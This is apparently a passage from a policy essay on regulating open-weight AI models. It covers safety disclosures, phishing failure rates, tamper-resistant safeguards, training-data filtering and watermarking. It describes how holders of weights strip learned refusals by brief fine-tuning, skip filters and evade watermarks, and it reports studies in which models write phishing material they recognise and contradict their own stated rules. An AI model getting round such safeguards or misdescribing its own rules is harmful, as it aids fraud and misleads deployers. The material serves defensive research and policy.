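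For now Beijing seems more interested in registering companies that do open-source work than in restricting them. The easier licensing it promises for such work would be automatic once a company had registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The commerce ministry says it worries that hostile groups could use AI to write malicious code and attack vital infrastructure. That overlaps with American concerns about cyberattacks, and neither government has shown much interest in regulating open models because of phishing.

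Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy would make passing American safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Beijing a reason to negotiate. Hedlin thinks Washington first needs strong open-weight models of its own, because otherwise a proposal to restrict such models would look like an attempt to damage China's industry.

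### Combining these measures with a baseline

A release gate can operate alongside a baseline, because the gate determines whether a capable model should be made public and the baseline sets out what every developer must do after release. The gate's test results could serve as the disclosure for large models, while a volunteer releasing a small model could write a few lines.

The gate and the baseline conflict over exemptions. Supporters of a gate can offer to exempt small developers entirely, which makes the gate easier to pass, but a baseline that exempted them would lose most of its value against fraud. A legislature that exempted small developers to get a testing law passed would probably not return to small models soon.

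Hosts could help to enforce a baseline against developers abroad. If American and European law allowed hosting platforms to list a model only when its page stated the model's safeguards, Alibaba would have to supply that statement to keep Qwen on Hugging Face, even though neither jurisdiction could easily fine Alibaba for omitting it. California will use hosts in this way from January 2027 for systems that make images, video and audio. Disclosure takes so little work that few developers would leave a popular site to avoid it. But nobody can currently meet a requirement for watermarks that survive alteration, so it would force developers to publish elsewhere.

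Tracing duties on hosts can partly substitute for tracing duties on developers. If every commercial host had to keep a generation log, investigators could often trace a phishing email to a customer account without a watermark from the developer. Developers' tracing tools would then be most useful for text generated on private machines, where users can most easily remove them. That weakens the case for requiring every volunteer developer to supply such tools, but does not eliminate it, because investigators without a watermark may not know which host's log to search.

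Punishing harmful use also requires evidence. Fraud is already a crime whatever software is used, but prosecutors must first identify the fraudster, and a tracing duty might help them do that. The Manhattan Institute's trade fits less well with a strict tracing duty, because a laboratory that had to guarantee traceability could not keep to a schedule of open releases.

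## Whether disclosing safety filters helps

A note saying "no safety filters" would satisfy the strict reading of the disclosure duty. But before a company offers the model to customers, it also needs to know how often the model will write a phishing email when asked.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A download includes only some of a developer's safeguards, so a disclosure has to specify where each one runs and whether it comes with the weights. Otherwise, a published refusal rate can mislead. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested four models through Microsoft's cloud service Azure and counted prompts blocked by Azure's own filter as refusals. That is a fair way to measure the service, but people who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't have Azure's filter.

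The disclosure also has to specify what each safeguard covers. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) examined the filter published with an early open image generator. The filter checked only for sexual content and let through violence and gore. This was not documented, so a company building a children's drawing app could easily have assumed that the filter blocked those too.

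Failure rates are harder to state than they look. *EvalSafetyGap* lists what a report on a defence should contain, including how often harmful requests succeed, how often the model refuses harmless ones, how many attempts the testers allowed, how they judged the answers, and which version they tested. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

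1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to get past a safety filter has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. At 5%, they almost always will. Real attempts are not independent. Near-identical wordings tend to fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one success, while an attacker who learns from each refusal raises it. A fraudster who has downloaded the weights can keep trying, and needs only one good email. For an open-weight model, the filter's failure rate over many attempts is therefore more informative than its failure rate on one.

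Retraining a model can weaken its learned refusals even when the new training data is harmless. A developer cannot test every use, but it can retrain the model once on ordinary data, such as customer-service chats, and publish the failure rates from before and after.

Here is what an entry might look like. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Larkspur-8B, version 1.2 (invented example) |
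|---|---|
| File | Hash (a short code computed from the file) that identifies this exact copy of the weights |
| Training data | Developer removed texts on biological and chemical weapons; fraud and marketing texts remain |
| Learned refusal | In the weights; covers weapons, self-harm, child abuse and fraud, in English and Spanish |
| Phishing emails, refusal only | English: 12% of 400 requests produced a usable email at the first attempt, 35% within ten attempts; Spanish: 21% and 52% |
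| Separate filter | Screens prompts; optional download; the model runs without it |
| Phishing emails, with filter | English: 3% at the first attempt, 11% within ten |
| Harmless office requests refused | 2% without the filter, 5% with it |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | Retraining on 2,000 customer-service chats raised first-attempt failures in English, without the filter, from 12% to 31% |
| Not tested | Phone scripts, other languages, long conversations |
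| Changes since version 1.1 | Stronger: Spanish refusal training added. Weaker: refusal no longer covers threatening debt-collection letters |
| Tester and contact | The developer, using a public test set; address for reporting new failures |

A software company reading this disclosure would know that it needs the filter, should test again after retraining, and would have to provide its own safeguards for customers in Poland.

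Volunteers could not easily fill in the table. The rule could let them write "not tested", which is honest and takes seconds, but if everyone could do this, the largest companies could skip the tests too. Lawmakers could require measured rates only for models above a certain number of downloads, or pay a public body to run one standard test on any model at no charge to the developer. Exempting volunteers from testing would do less damage than exempting them from the baseline, since they would still have to say what they had not tested.

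### Why a description needs outcome figures

*GuardPhish* (Mishra et al., April 2026) shows that a description of a safety filter can reveal little about how a model behaves. Its main finding was an "enforcement gap", in which models recognise phishing requests but still carry them out. Five open models labelled the full set of prompts, about half of which ask for phishing material. The researchers then asked those five models and three others to carry out a sample of 800 prompts, covering fake websites, emails, text messages and phone calls, and counted how often the output was ready to use.

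| Model | Agreement with the final labels | Prompts that produced a usable phishing email | Prompts that produced a usable phone script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 4% | 19.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.2% | 89% | 91.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.1% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 96.2% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.8% | 45.5% | 75% |

Llama was the worst at labelling prompts but by far the safest at writing emails. Gemma and Mistral labelled prompts almost equally well, but Mistral wrote nearly twice as many usable emails. Any of the five developers could have written "trained to refuse harmful requests, no separate filter", and a deployer could not have told from that whether the model would write the email 4% of the time or 89%.

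The five models' own votes decided most of the labels, which inflates their scores. The labelling scores cover the whole collection but the writing scores cover only the sample, so the study does not directly count the prompts that a model both recognised and carried out. That number must still be large. Gemma missed only about 1% of phishing prompts, so it must have recognised most of the requests it fulfilled. Each writing score is based on 200 prompts, so Llama's 4% is eight emails, which is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 8%.

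A single accuracy figure can mislead about filters too. Mishra and colleagues' best filter was 98.27% accurate on a collection split evenly between phishing and harmless prompts. Suppose it has the same error rate on both kinds of prompt, and a real office assistant receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them for phishing. The filter would catch about 98 of the 100 but also block around 1,700 ordinary requests, so only about one blocked request in 19 would be phishing. A deployer who discovers this after installation may switch the filter off. The disclosure should therefore give the rates of missed phishing requests and false alarms separately.

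False alarms also affect some users more than others. The models in the study often wrongly flagged questions about recognising phishing, such as how to spot a web address imitating Amazon's. A company that trains staff in security would want to know that before choosing a filter.

### What developers publish now

The closest evidence on current practice comes from *EvalSafetyGap*, which compares the public evidence on ten models. Six are open-weight: Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4, Qwen 3.5, Mistral Large 3 and Phi-4. The survey found a published success rate for single attacks on four of these six, but a rate for a hundred attempts only for DeepSeek V3.2. Closed developers were hardly better on repeated attacks, with a figure for one model out of four.

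The difference was larger on governance. *EvalSafetyGap* also scored each model on transparency and on how far outsiders could audit it. The closed models averaged about 0.63 out of 1 and the open ones about 0.36. Open developers outscored closed ones on the 2023 index, but that index covered much more than safety.

These numbers are a rough guide at best. The survey uses its own rubric, the ten models are not a random sample, and some of the published figures may come from outside testers. One table marks 13 of the 70 underlying scores as estimates, and another marks 27. Several of the open models also have successors.

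*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 model cards, the pages where developers usually document their models, which found that developers fill them in very unevenly. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts well-known models by what their developers had released as of October. Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 came with weights but without their training data or the code used to build them. Thirteen projects, including Ai2's OLMo and Switzerland's Apertus, had published nearly all of their weights, data and code. Even those releases would not include the failure rates in the invented entry above unless the developer had measured them.

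A duty to publish failure rates would fill part of this gap, but only if developers measured the same thing. Shared tests such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardise parts of measuring refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* reviewed 373 studies and found no broader protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models. Without such a protocol, and without evidence for a universal safety floor, a law has little basis for limiting failures to, say, 5% of phishing requests. It could still require every developer to run one named test and publish the result. A poor result would then inform buyers without making the model illegal.

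### Checking what a developer says

The easiest way to write a disclosure would be to ask the model what it refuses. Mittal tested how well this works on GPT-4.1, the reasoning model o4-mini and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. For each of 45 categories of harm, a script asked each model five questions about its own rules, such as whether it made exceptions. Another model sorted the answers into types, such as refusing always or refusing except under stated conditions. Mittal then gave each model harmful and harmless prompts in fresh conversations and compared 47,496 results with the stated rules.

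On average, o4-mini's behaviour matched its stated rules 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek and 25% for Llama. The o4-mini score leaves out 13 categories in which the model did not describe a rule clearly enough to test. Llama's stated rule was to refuse without exception in 36 of the 45 categories, but its behaviour in those categories matched the rule only about 21% of the time. All four models did worse on reworded prompts. For example, GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful prompts but only 23% of variants with the same content in different wording or another language.

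Some of the mismatch comes from the method. The questions push a model towards firm commitments, and not every category is obviously harmful. For example, DeepSeek claimed to refuse all religious proselytising, then wrote a cheerful post promoting Hinduism. DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted the rules and was also one of the four models tested, although Mittal describes the sorting model as external to them. This probably did not change the ranking, because GPT-4o agreed with 87% of DeepSeek's classifications. The figures don't test what developers have written about their models, but they do show that a developer who copies a model's description of itself into the disclosure will publish something badly wrong.

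A disclosure can also be accurate when published and later change. Zhu collected every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, a type of document that California now requires from the largest developers. He compared successive versions, commitment by commitment, and checked whether the company's own account of the revision made clear that each commitment had changed, and in which direction.

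In the eight revisions that came with such an account, 64% of the 392 significant changes failed that test. On a looser standard, which accepts an account that names only the general type of commitment, 30% failed. On the stricter standard, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

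Language models did most of the coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The models agreed well on which changes were significant, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. That uncertainty matters more for the 64% than for the 30%. The percentages also can't be assumed to apply to notes about phishing filters, because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks. The reason changes go unannounced is probably the same, though, since whoever summarizes a new version describes its main purpose and overlooks the rest.

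Zhu proposes that developers list each significant change and its direction, though he would also accept a marked-up copy showing every edit. In one Anthropic revision that he traced, the marked-up copy showed all five significant changes, while the two written summaries missed two of them on the stricter standard. For open-weight models, the version history also needs to tie each entry to the file's hash, which changes whenever the weights do. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a document without giving it a new version number, and a model's page on a hosting platform is just as easy to edit. Without the hash, such an edit would leave people who downloaded last year's weights reading about a different file.

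Outsiders can check some claims about an open-weight model without anyone's permission. They can run the phishing test on the weights with and without the filter, then repeat it after retraining. A hosting platform could do this for popular models and publish its results alongside the developer's. The developer of a closed model can alter the service after the test or serve testers something different.

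Claims about training are much harder to check. If a developer says it removed texts on biological weapons and publishes its data and code, outsiders still cannot confirm that this data and code produced the model's weights, according to Zingg and colleagues. Repeating the training costs too much for nearly everyone, and two runs on the same data end with different weights. Methods for verifying training work on models of around a billion parameters but not yet on leading ones. Another approach is to train the model inside secure hardware that signs a record of the code, the data and the result. So far this has worked only for small models and for retraining, and users must trust the hardware maker instead of the developer.

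Auditors could fill some of that gap if they had access to information the public lacks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published information alone cannot justify trust in leading developers, partly because some information is rightly kept confidential and partly because what is published takes expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, internal records and staff. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, disclose financial ties, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Their findings would lapse if changes to the system undermined them.

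The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. The proposal is about companies at or near the frontier, and an audit of this kind would cost far more than most open-weight projects spend on training. A public test that anyone can repeat is more realistic for a small model. Auditors would be most useful for the large open-weight developers, who may hold unfavourable test results that outsiders cannot learn from the weights.

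### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Fraudsters can also read what developers disclose. The developers of Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose filter missed violence, gave a different reason for secrecy. They published the filter's code but hid the list of 17 concepts it blocked, telling Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit terms. The researchers agreed that this was a valid concern but thought the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it.

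Despite the secrecy, Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts on the list exactly and came very close on the other two. They argue that the missing documentation stopped application developers from seeing the filter's gaps and adding stronger blockers. It also concealed odd errors. The filter blocked eight of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden instead. They rely on an old rule of computer security that a system should stay safe even when attackers know how it works. They recommend clear documentation, a public and regularly updated list of known failures, and a contact for people who find new ones.

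Florian Tramèr co-authored both that paper and the October 2026 review by Zingg and colleagues, which is more cautious about openness. The review covers language models whose developers publish the weights, data and code. It cites some evidence that attackers succeed more often when they have access to a model's guardrails. It also finds that someone who knows how a developer filters training data can plant harmful material that gets through the filter. The reviewers worry more about this second risk, because data filtering is one of the few safeguards that still works after the weights are public.

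They also share the Centre for Future Generations' doubt that openness helps fix flaws in language models as effectively as it does in software. They add that the developer may have no cheap and reliable way to fix a flaw, even for users who want the fix.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because what secrecy protects depends on where the safeguard is. If a filter is published alongside the weights, hiding its error rates does nothing to stop a fraudster, who will leave the filter out, and it keeps honest deployers from knowing how well the filter works. The same is largely true of learned refusal, which a fraudster can test on his own machine. Secrecy protects more for a closed service or a platform hosting an open model, which can publish what its filter covers and how often it fails while keeping the exact rules secret.

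The case for confidentiality is strongest for training-data filters, because a developer cannot remove material planted by attackers from copies that people have already downloaded. The developer could publish which topics it removed and what effect that had, and show the detailed method only to auditors. Lists of known failures need similar care. They can warn deployers that refusal is weak in long conversations, but publishing the exact prompts that get past refusals would help attackers for as long as anyone keeps the old weights.

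Publishing failure rates could also help a fraudster choose a model. Mishra and colleagues' results, for example, show that Phi-3 writes usable phishing emails far more often than Llama does. But a fraudster could find that out himself in an evening, and the makers of uncensored models already advertise them. Disclosure would probably give him little extra help, while it could inform a company that is choosing a model for its staff and may never run such a test.

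The benefit depends on whether deployers read the figures and act on them, which none of these studies measured. A hosting platform could find out fairly easily by showing the failure rates to a random half of the people who open a model's page and comparing how many in each half download the filter.

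## How far safeguards survive once weights are public

A disclosed failure rate describes the model as released, not copies that people later alter. How much of a safeguard they can undo depends on where the developer put it.

### What a holder of the weights can undo

The safeguards on a hosted service don't come with downloaded weights, so a developer can at most delay their loss by publishing the weights later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI let vetted security partners test before it published the weights. Z.AI staff co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

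A separate filter takes no skill to defeat because the user can choose not to run it. Tse and colleagues still think filters are useful because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated misusers and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own safety systems.

Removing learned refusal requires changing the weights, but that takes little work. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which a handful of further training steps (small adjustments to the weights, each made after the model processes a batch of examples) was enough. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that removal took under ten minutes in a test with the safety group Alice.

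Unlike other safeguards, filtering texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data leaves the model without that knowledge instead of blocking access to it. An attacker then has to supply the missing material.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse open-weight models into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't modify weights. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams can re-engineer it, and a few well-resourced organisations have data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. The links between the groups matter more than any one group, because one professional team can supply its altered copy to all the ordinary users. The largest models are a partial exception, since they take so much computing power to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse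 them.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Their method, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round of training, the developer runs simulated attacks that try to bring the harmful ability back, measures how far they got, and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would achieve less. In simplified form, the training looks for weights that minimise

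a × H(weights after a simulated attack) + b × L(weights as released)

Here H is the harmful ability that the attack recovered, L is the ordinary ability that the safeguard removed, and a and b set how much each counts. Without L, a developer could get a perfect score by overwriting the model with noise.

The team first trained the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible. The model learned to disrupt the attack for a few steps, but then the attacker recovered. Training the model instead to stay as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text eventually blocked the simulated attack from beginning to end.

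Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked their finished models in up to 26 ways, many of which they had not used in training, and the safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They had added some of these attacks to the tests after those attacks broke earlier versions of the method. This is good practice, but it also suggests that other attacks might still succeed. The claim covers attackers with limited computing power, who might stop at 500 steps, and excludes jailbreak prompts. The team reasoned that anyone willing to spend a large share of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards instead.

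In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined case studies of several defences of this kind and cautioned against relying too heavily on them in their current state. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that the Qi and Wei study and another found that TAR struggled to withstand retraining and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

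Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to well-defined threats that they have examined rigorously. The same advice would suit disclosures. For example, a developer could report that a refusal survived 500 steps of retraining on a named dataset, which others can check, instead of using an uncheckable phrase like "tamper-resistant."

Researchers have proposed many more defences since, without a clear breakthrough. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the best of these methods withstood only several hundred training steps when outsiders attacked them. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Some of that difference comes from the units, because at 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

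Defences are also hard to compare because each paper uses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. Even this may be too narrow if it leads developers to focus on retraining, since, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues, someone who runs a model privately may not need to change its weights at all to get around its safeguards.

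Newer research has a narrower goal. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can stop a released model from acquiring one specific ability through later training while keeping it useful for everything else. Such a method would be better suited to blocking abilities in a dangerous branch of science than to preventing fraud, because fraud needs only ordinary office skills.

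Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle for attackers. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can get engineering help from another AI model. Tamper resistance then mostly raises the attacker's costs, which the post still considers frighteningly low.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The methods above all try to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why the methods fail, since retraining seems to revive knowledge that was still there. They therefore tested what happens when a model never learns the subject.

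The team chose to filter out biology relevant to biological weapons, and used two stages to limit the computing power needed for an enormous dataset. The first stage searched for words on a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than nine in ten documents contained too few of these words to raise concern and went straight into the training data. A small classifier trained to tell risky biology from ordinary biology then selected which of the rest to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

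The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. One was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the total, including plenty of harmless science.

The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear loss.

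The filtered models also withstood far more retraining than the suppressed ones. The team trained them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of biology text that filtering had removed, over 10,000 steps, and they still showed substantial resistance. The team estimates that this is more than ten times the retraining that earlier methods could withstand. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best earlier methods, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. This difference matters to honest companies, which routinely retrain models and may never check whether they have broken the safeguards.

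In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $100 at an assumed $3 an hour for each. It used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands.

The researchers think the harder part of an attack would be getting the data. The test they used and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. They guess that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, but nobody has measured how much effort a useful dataset takes. If the first attacker shares the dataset or the retrained model, later attackers don't have to pay for it.

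Filtering has a second weakness, because a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. To test this, the team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences held when the team combined retraining with supplied text.

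O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right document could read it directly, so a model that repeats it adds little. This argument is more convincing when the information is in one clear paragraph than when it is spread across many papers that a novice could not piece together. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than beginners do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at researching it. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this in large models.

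Filtering training data works less well when the harm comes from what a model is willing to do. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues retested one of these models and found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining. They speculate that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, but can become rude or willing to help with bad requests without those documents. Helping with phishing depends more on this willingness than on precise facts.

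### What remains unsolved

The 2026 review by Casper and colleagues lists 16 open technical problems, from the choice of training data to tracking models after release. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so the review is not an independent endorsement of data filtering, though it is frank about the method's limits.

Nobody knows how far the biology result for data filtering extends. Filtering has not worked for narrow topics within a science, and a version of it that OpenAI researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Outsiders can't easily work out why results differ, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Filtering may be especially difficult in computer security, since the knowledge needed to repair a flaw overlaps with the knowledge needed to exploit it.

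Filtering may also work less well at larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues' models are small, have had no training as chatbots and can't compete with other open models of their size. A larger model may learn more from the few documents a filter misses, and filters have to work across many languages. A capable model might also piece together a dangerous ability from texts that each look harmless.

No known defence stops the combined attack that beat every defence in the biology experiment. One idea is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals learns something wrong. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training models on rewritten biology papers. It did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because any biology-like text helped them guess.

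Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful uses before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public evidence that leading open developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Skipping such tests leaves more dangerous ability unmeasured in larger models because, according to Tse and colleagues, the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow.

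The review leaves open whether any amount of tamper resistance can be a meaningful barrier. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome.

### Three possible duties and three kinds of user

The proposed baseline would make developers disclose their safeguards but would not require them to have any. Legislators who wanted more could require developers to include a safety filter, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or filter the training data. The effect of each safeguard depends on who is using the model.

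Careless users mean no harm, or haven't thought about it, and run the model without changing it. Opportunists want to do something harmful and will spend an evening on it, but can't retrain a model. Determined experts have the skill, time and money to alter one.

| Duty | Careless user | Opportunist | Determined expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship a filter | Helps if the filter is on by default | Little effect once he learns that he can leave it out | No effect |
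| Train in refusals | Helps without any installation, but harmless retraining can weaken it | Stops him until he finds a copy without refusals | Minutes or hours of work |
| Filter training data | Prevents accidental help with a few dangerous sciences, and survives harmless retraining | Works for those sciences, since copies without refusals lack the knowledge too; does nothing about fraud | Raises the cost of data and expertise; he can also put documents in the prompt |

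A requirement to ship a safety filter with the weights would be easy to meet, because a volunteer could package an existing one, such as Llama Guard. The filter would help a small company that puts a chatbot on its website and would not have thought to add one, unless false alarms led the company to switch it off.

A duty to refuse harmful requests would reach more people, since refusals work as soon as someone opens the model. The wide spread of results in Mishra and colleagues' phishing tests suggests that developers could also do much better without new science. A rule that moved every developer towards the best of those results would stop some impulsive misuse.

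Not every published model is a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues released their models for research, without training them to hold a conversation or refuse requests. A blanket duty would make such releases illegal unless lawmakers exempted them, and the exemption would need careful wording because anyone can turn such a model into a chatbot.

Data filtering is the only one of the three that still gives some protection after an expert has published an altered copy. It is also the hardest to require of everyone, because only a developer who trains a model from scratch can do it. A student who retrains Qwen to write poetry inherits whatever Alibaba put in or left out. Lawmakers would have to name the subjects to remove, which looks possible for biological weapons and much harder for hacking. To check compliance, outsiders could test the model on those subjects before and after retraining it.

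The duties therefore suit different laws. Against fraud, which small models can already assist, only filters and refusals help, and they work mainly on careless people and less persistent opportunists. Data filtering belongs in a rule for the few companies that train large models from scratch, because the dangers it reduces come from specialist knowledge that small models mostly cannot use. Even in that rule, lawmakers should be cautious about prescribing a method. *Beyond the Binary* calls for developers to build safeguards into the models themselves, but describes the available approaches as early-stage and technically demanding.

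Whichever duty they chose, lawmakers could not sensibly require safeguards to last or traceability to be guaranteed, because safeguards and watermarks trained into the weights are open to the same kinds of tampering. A law could instead require developers to try to remove their own safeguards by a stated method before release and publish the results. Casper and colleagues warn that poor tests encourage developers to build superficial safeguards that pass them, so the regulator would need to change the test from time to time and let outsiders try their own attacks.

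## Whether content tracing works on open weights

A regulator could require developers to try to remove their own watermarks before release, as it might require them to do with refusals. Several current methods would pass such a test on the weights as released, but further training weakens all of them. A fraudster can also avoid watermarks by choosing a model that never had one.

### The green-list test

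A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and separate software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. In the best-known watermark, this software uses a secret key and the preceding token to select part of the vocabulary as "green", then adds a small bonus to the green tokens' scores. The selection looks random and changes with every new token. Readers don't notice the watermark because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways.

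Anyone who writes without the key lands on green tokens only as often as chance allows. The detector has the key, so it can rebuild each green list and count the hits. It then computes

z = (g − pT) / √(p(1 − p)T)

where g is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens, and p the share of the vocabulary that is green. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom is the size of a typical chance variation.

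If p is 0.25, an unmarked email of 200 tokens, about 150 words, would contain about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. A count of 80 gives a z of about 4.9, and fewer than one unmarked email in 100,000 would reach that count by chance. At 60 green tokens, z is about 1.6, and about six in every hundred unmarked emails would score that high.

Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold. At z = 2.33 the detector wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts, and at 1.64 about 5%. Most studies of open-weight watermarks report detection rates at one of these two settings. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, admit that 5% is high for practical use and say they chose it to suit the current strength of the watermarks. A mail provider that checked a million unmarked emails at that setting would flag about 50,000 of them.

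Watermarks are harder to detect in shorter texts. If 40% of the tokens are green, a text of 200 tokens scores 4.9, but one of 50 tokens scores 2.4. A fraudulent text message of 30 tokens would score 1.9 and be missed by a detector set to a 1% false positive rate.

The mark also needs some freedom in the choice of words. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested the ordinary green-list method on several kinds of text at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The method caught over 99% of marked passages in the style of scientific papers but less than half of the marked Python code, where often only one next token works. Phishing emails are much closer to scientific papers than to code in how much freedom they allow.

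### A mark that lives in the software

The software that picks each token adds the bonus for green tokens, and the weights don't contain it. A closed service runs both, so every customer gets marked text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes only the weights, which produce the scores, and the deployer supplies the software that picks tokens. Standard programs for running downloaded models don't add the bonus unless someone sets it up, so the fraudster running a model on his own machine gets unmarked text without having to remove a watermark.

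For an honest deployer, though, this kind of watermark has the advantage that retraining the model does not remove it, because the software adds the bonus at every step whatever the weights are. A company that adapts Qwen for customer service, or a platform that hosts it, could also use its own key. Marks in the weights are useful mainly when the person running the model will not cooperate or has never heard of watermarks.

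### Putting the mark into the weights

The first draft of the EU's marking code asked for marks in the weights, and researchers have found several ways to make them.

**Distillation** trains a copy of the model to match the original's probabilities with the green-list bonus applied, so the copy favours green tokens without needing the bonus. Ordinary software running the copy then produces marked text, which the same z-test detects. However, the copy learns the rule imperfectly because the choice of green tokens looks arbitrary. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a copy picked green tokens less consistently than its teacher. When the green list depended on two preceding tokens instead of one, the detector could barely distinguish the copy's text from unmarked text.

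**GaussMark** needs no training. The developer uses a secret key to draw a long list of small random numbers and adds them to some of the model's weights, which shifts its word choices slightly. To check a text, the detector takes the original model and works out how each of those weights would have to change to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, these changes tend to agree with the secret numbers. The score is

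ψ = (ξ · s) / (σ‖s‖)

where ξ is the list of secret numbers, σ their typical size, and s the list of changes (mathematically, the gradient of the text's log-probability). On text that has nothing to do with the key, ψ behaves like z, so the threshold for 1% false positives is again 2.33.

Larger random numbers make the mark easier to find but the writing worse. **MarkTune** (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) tries to avoid this trade-off. It starts with small random numbers, then trains the model by rewarding it for writing text with a high ψ. A penalty keeps the writing close to human text or to the output of a stronger model. Keeping the model close to its original version, the usual way to protect quality, would work against the mark, because any mark changes the model. On Llama 2 7B, with 500 news-style texts of 200 tokens and 1% false positives, the detection rate rose from 71% for GaussMark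 to 98%, with no loss in the usual measure of fluency.

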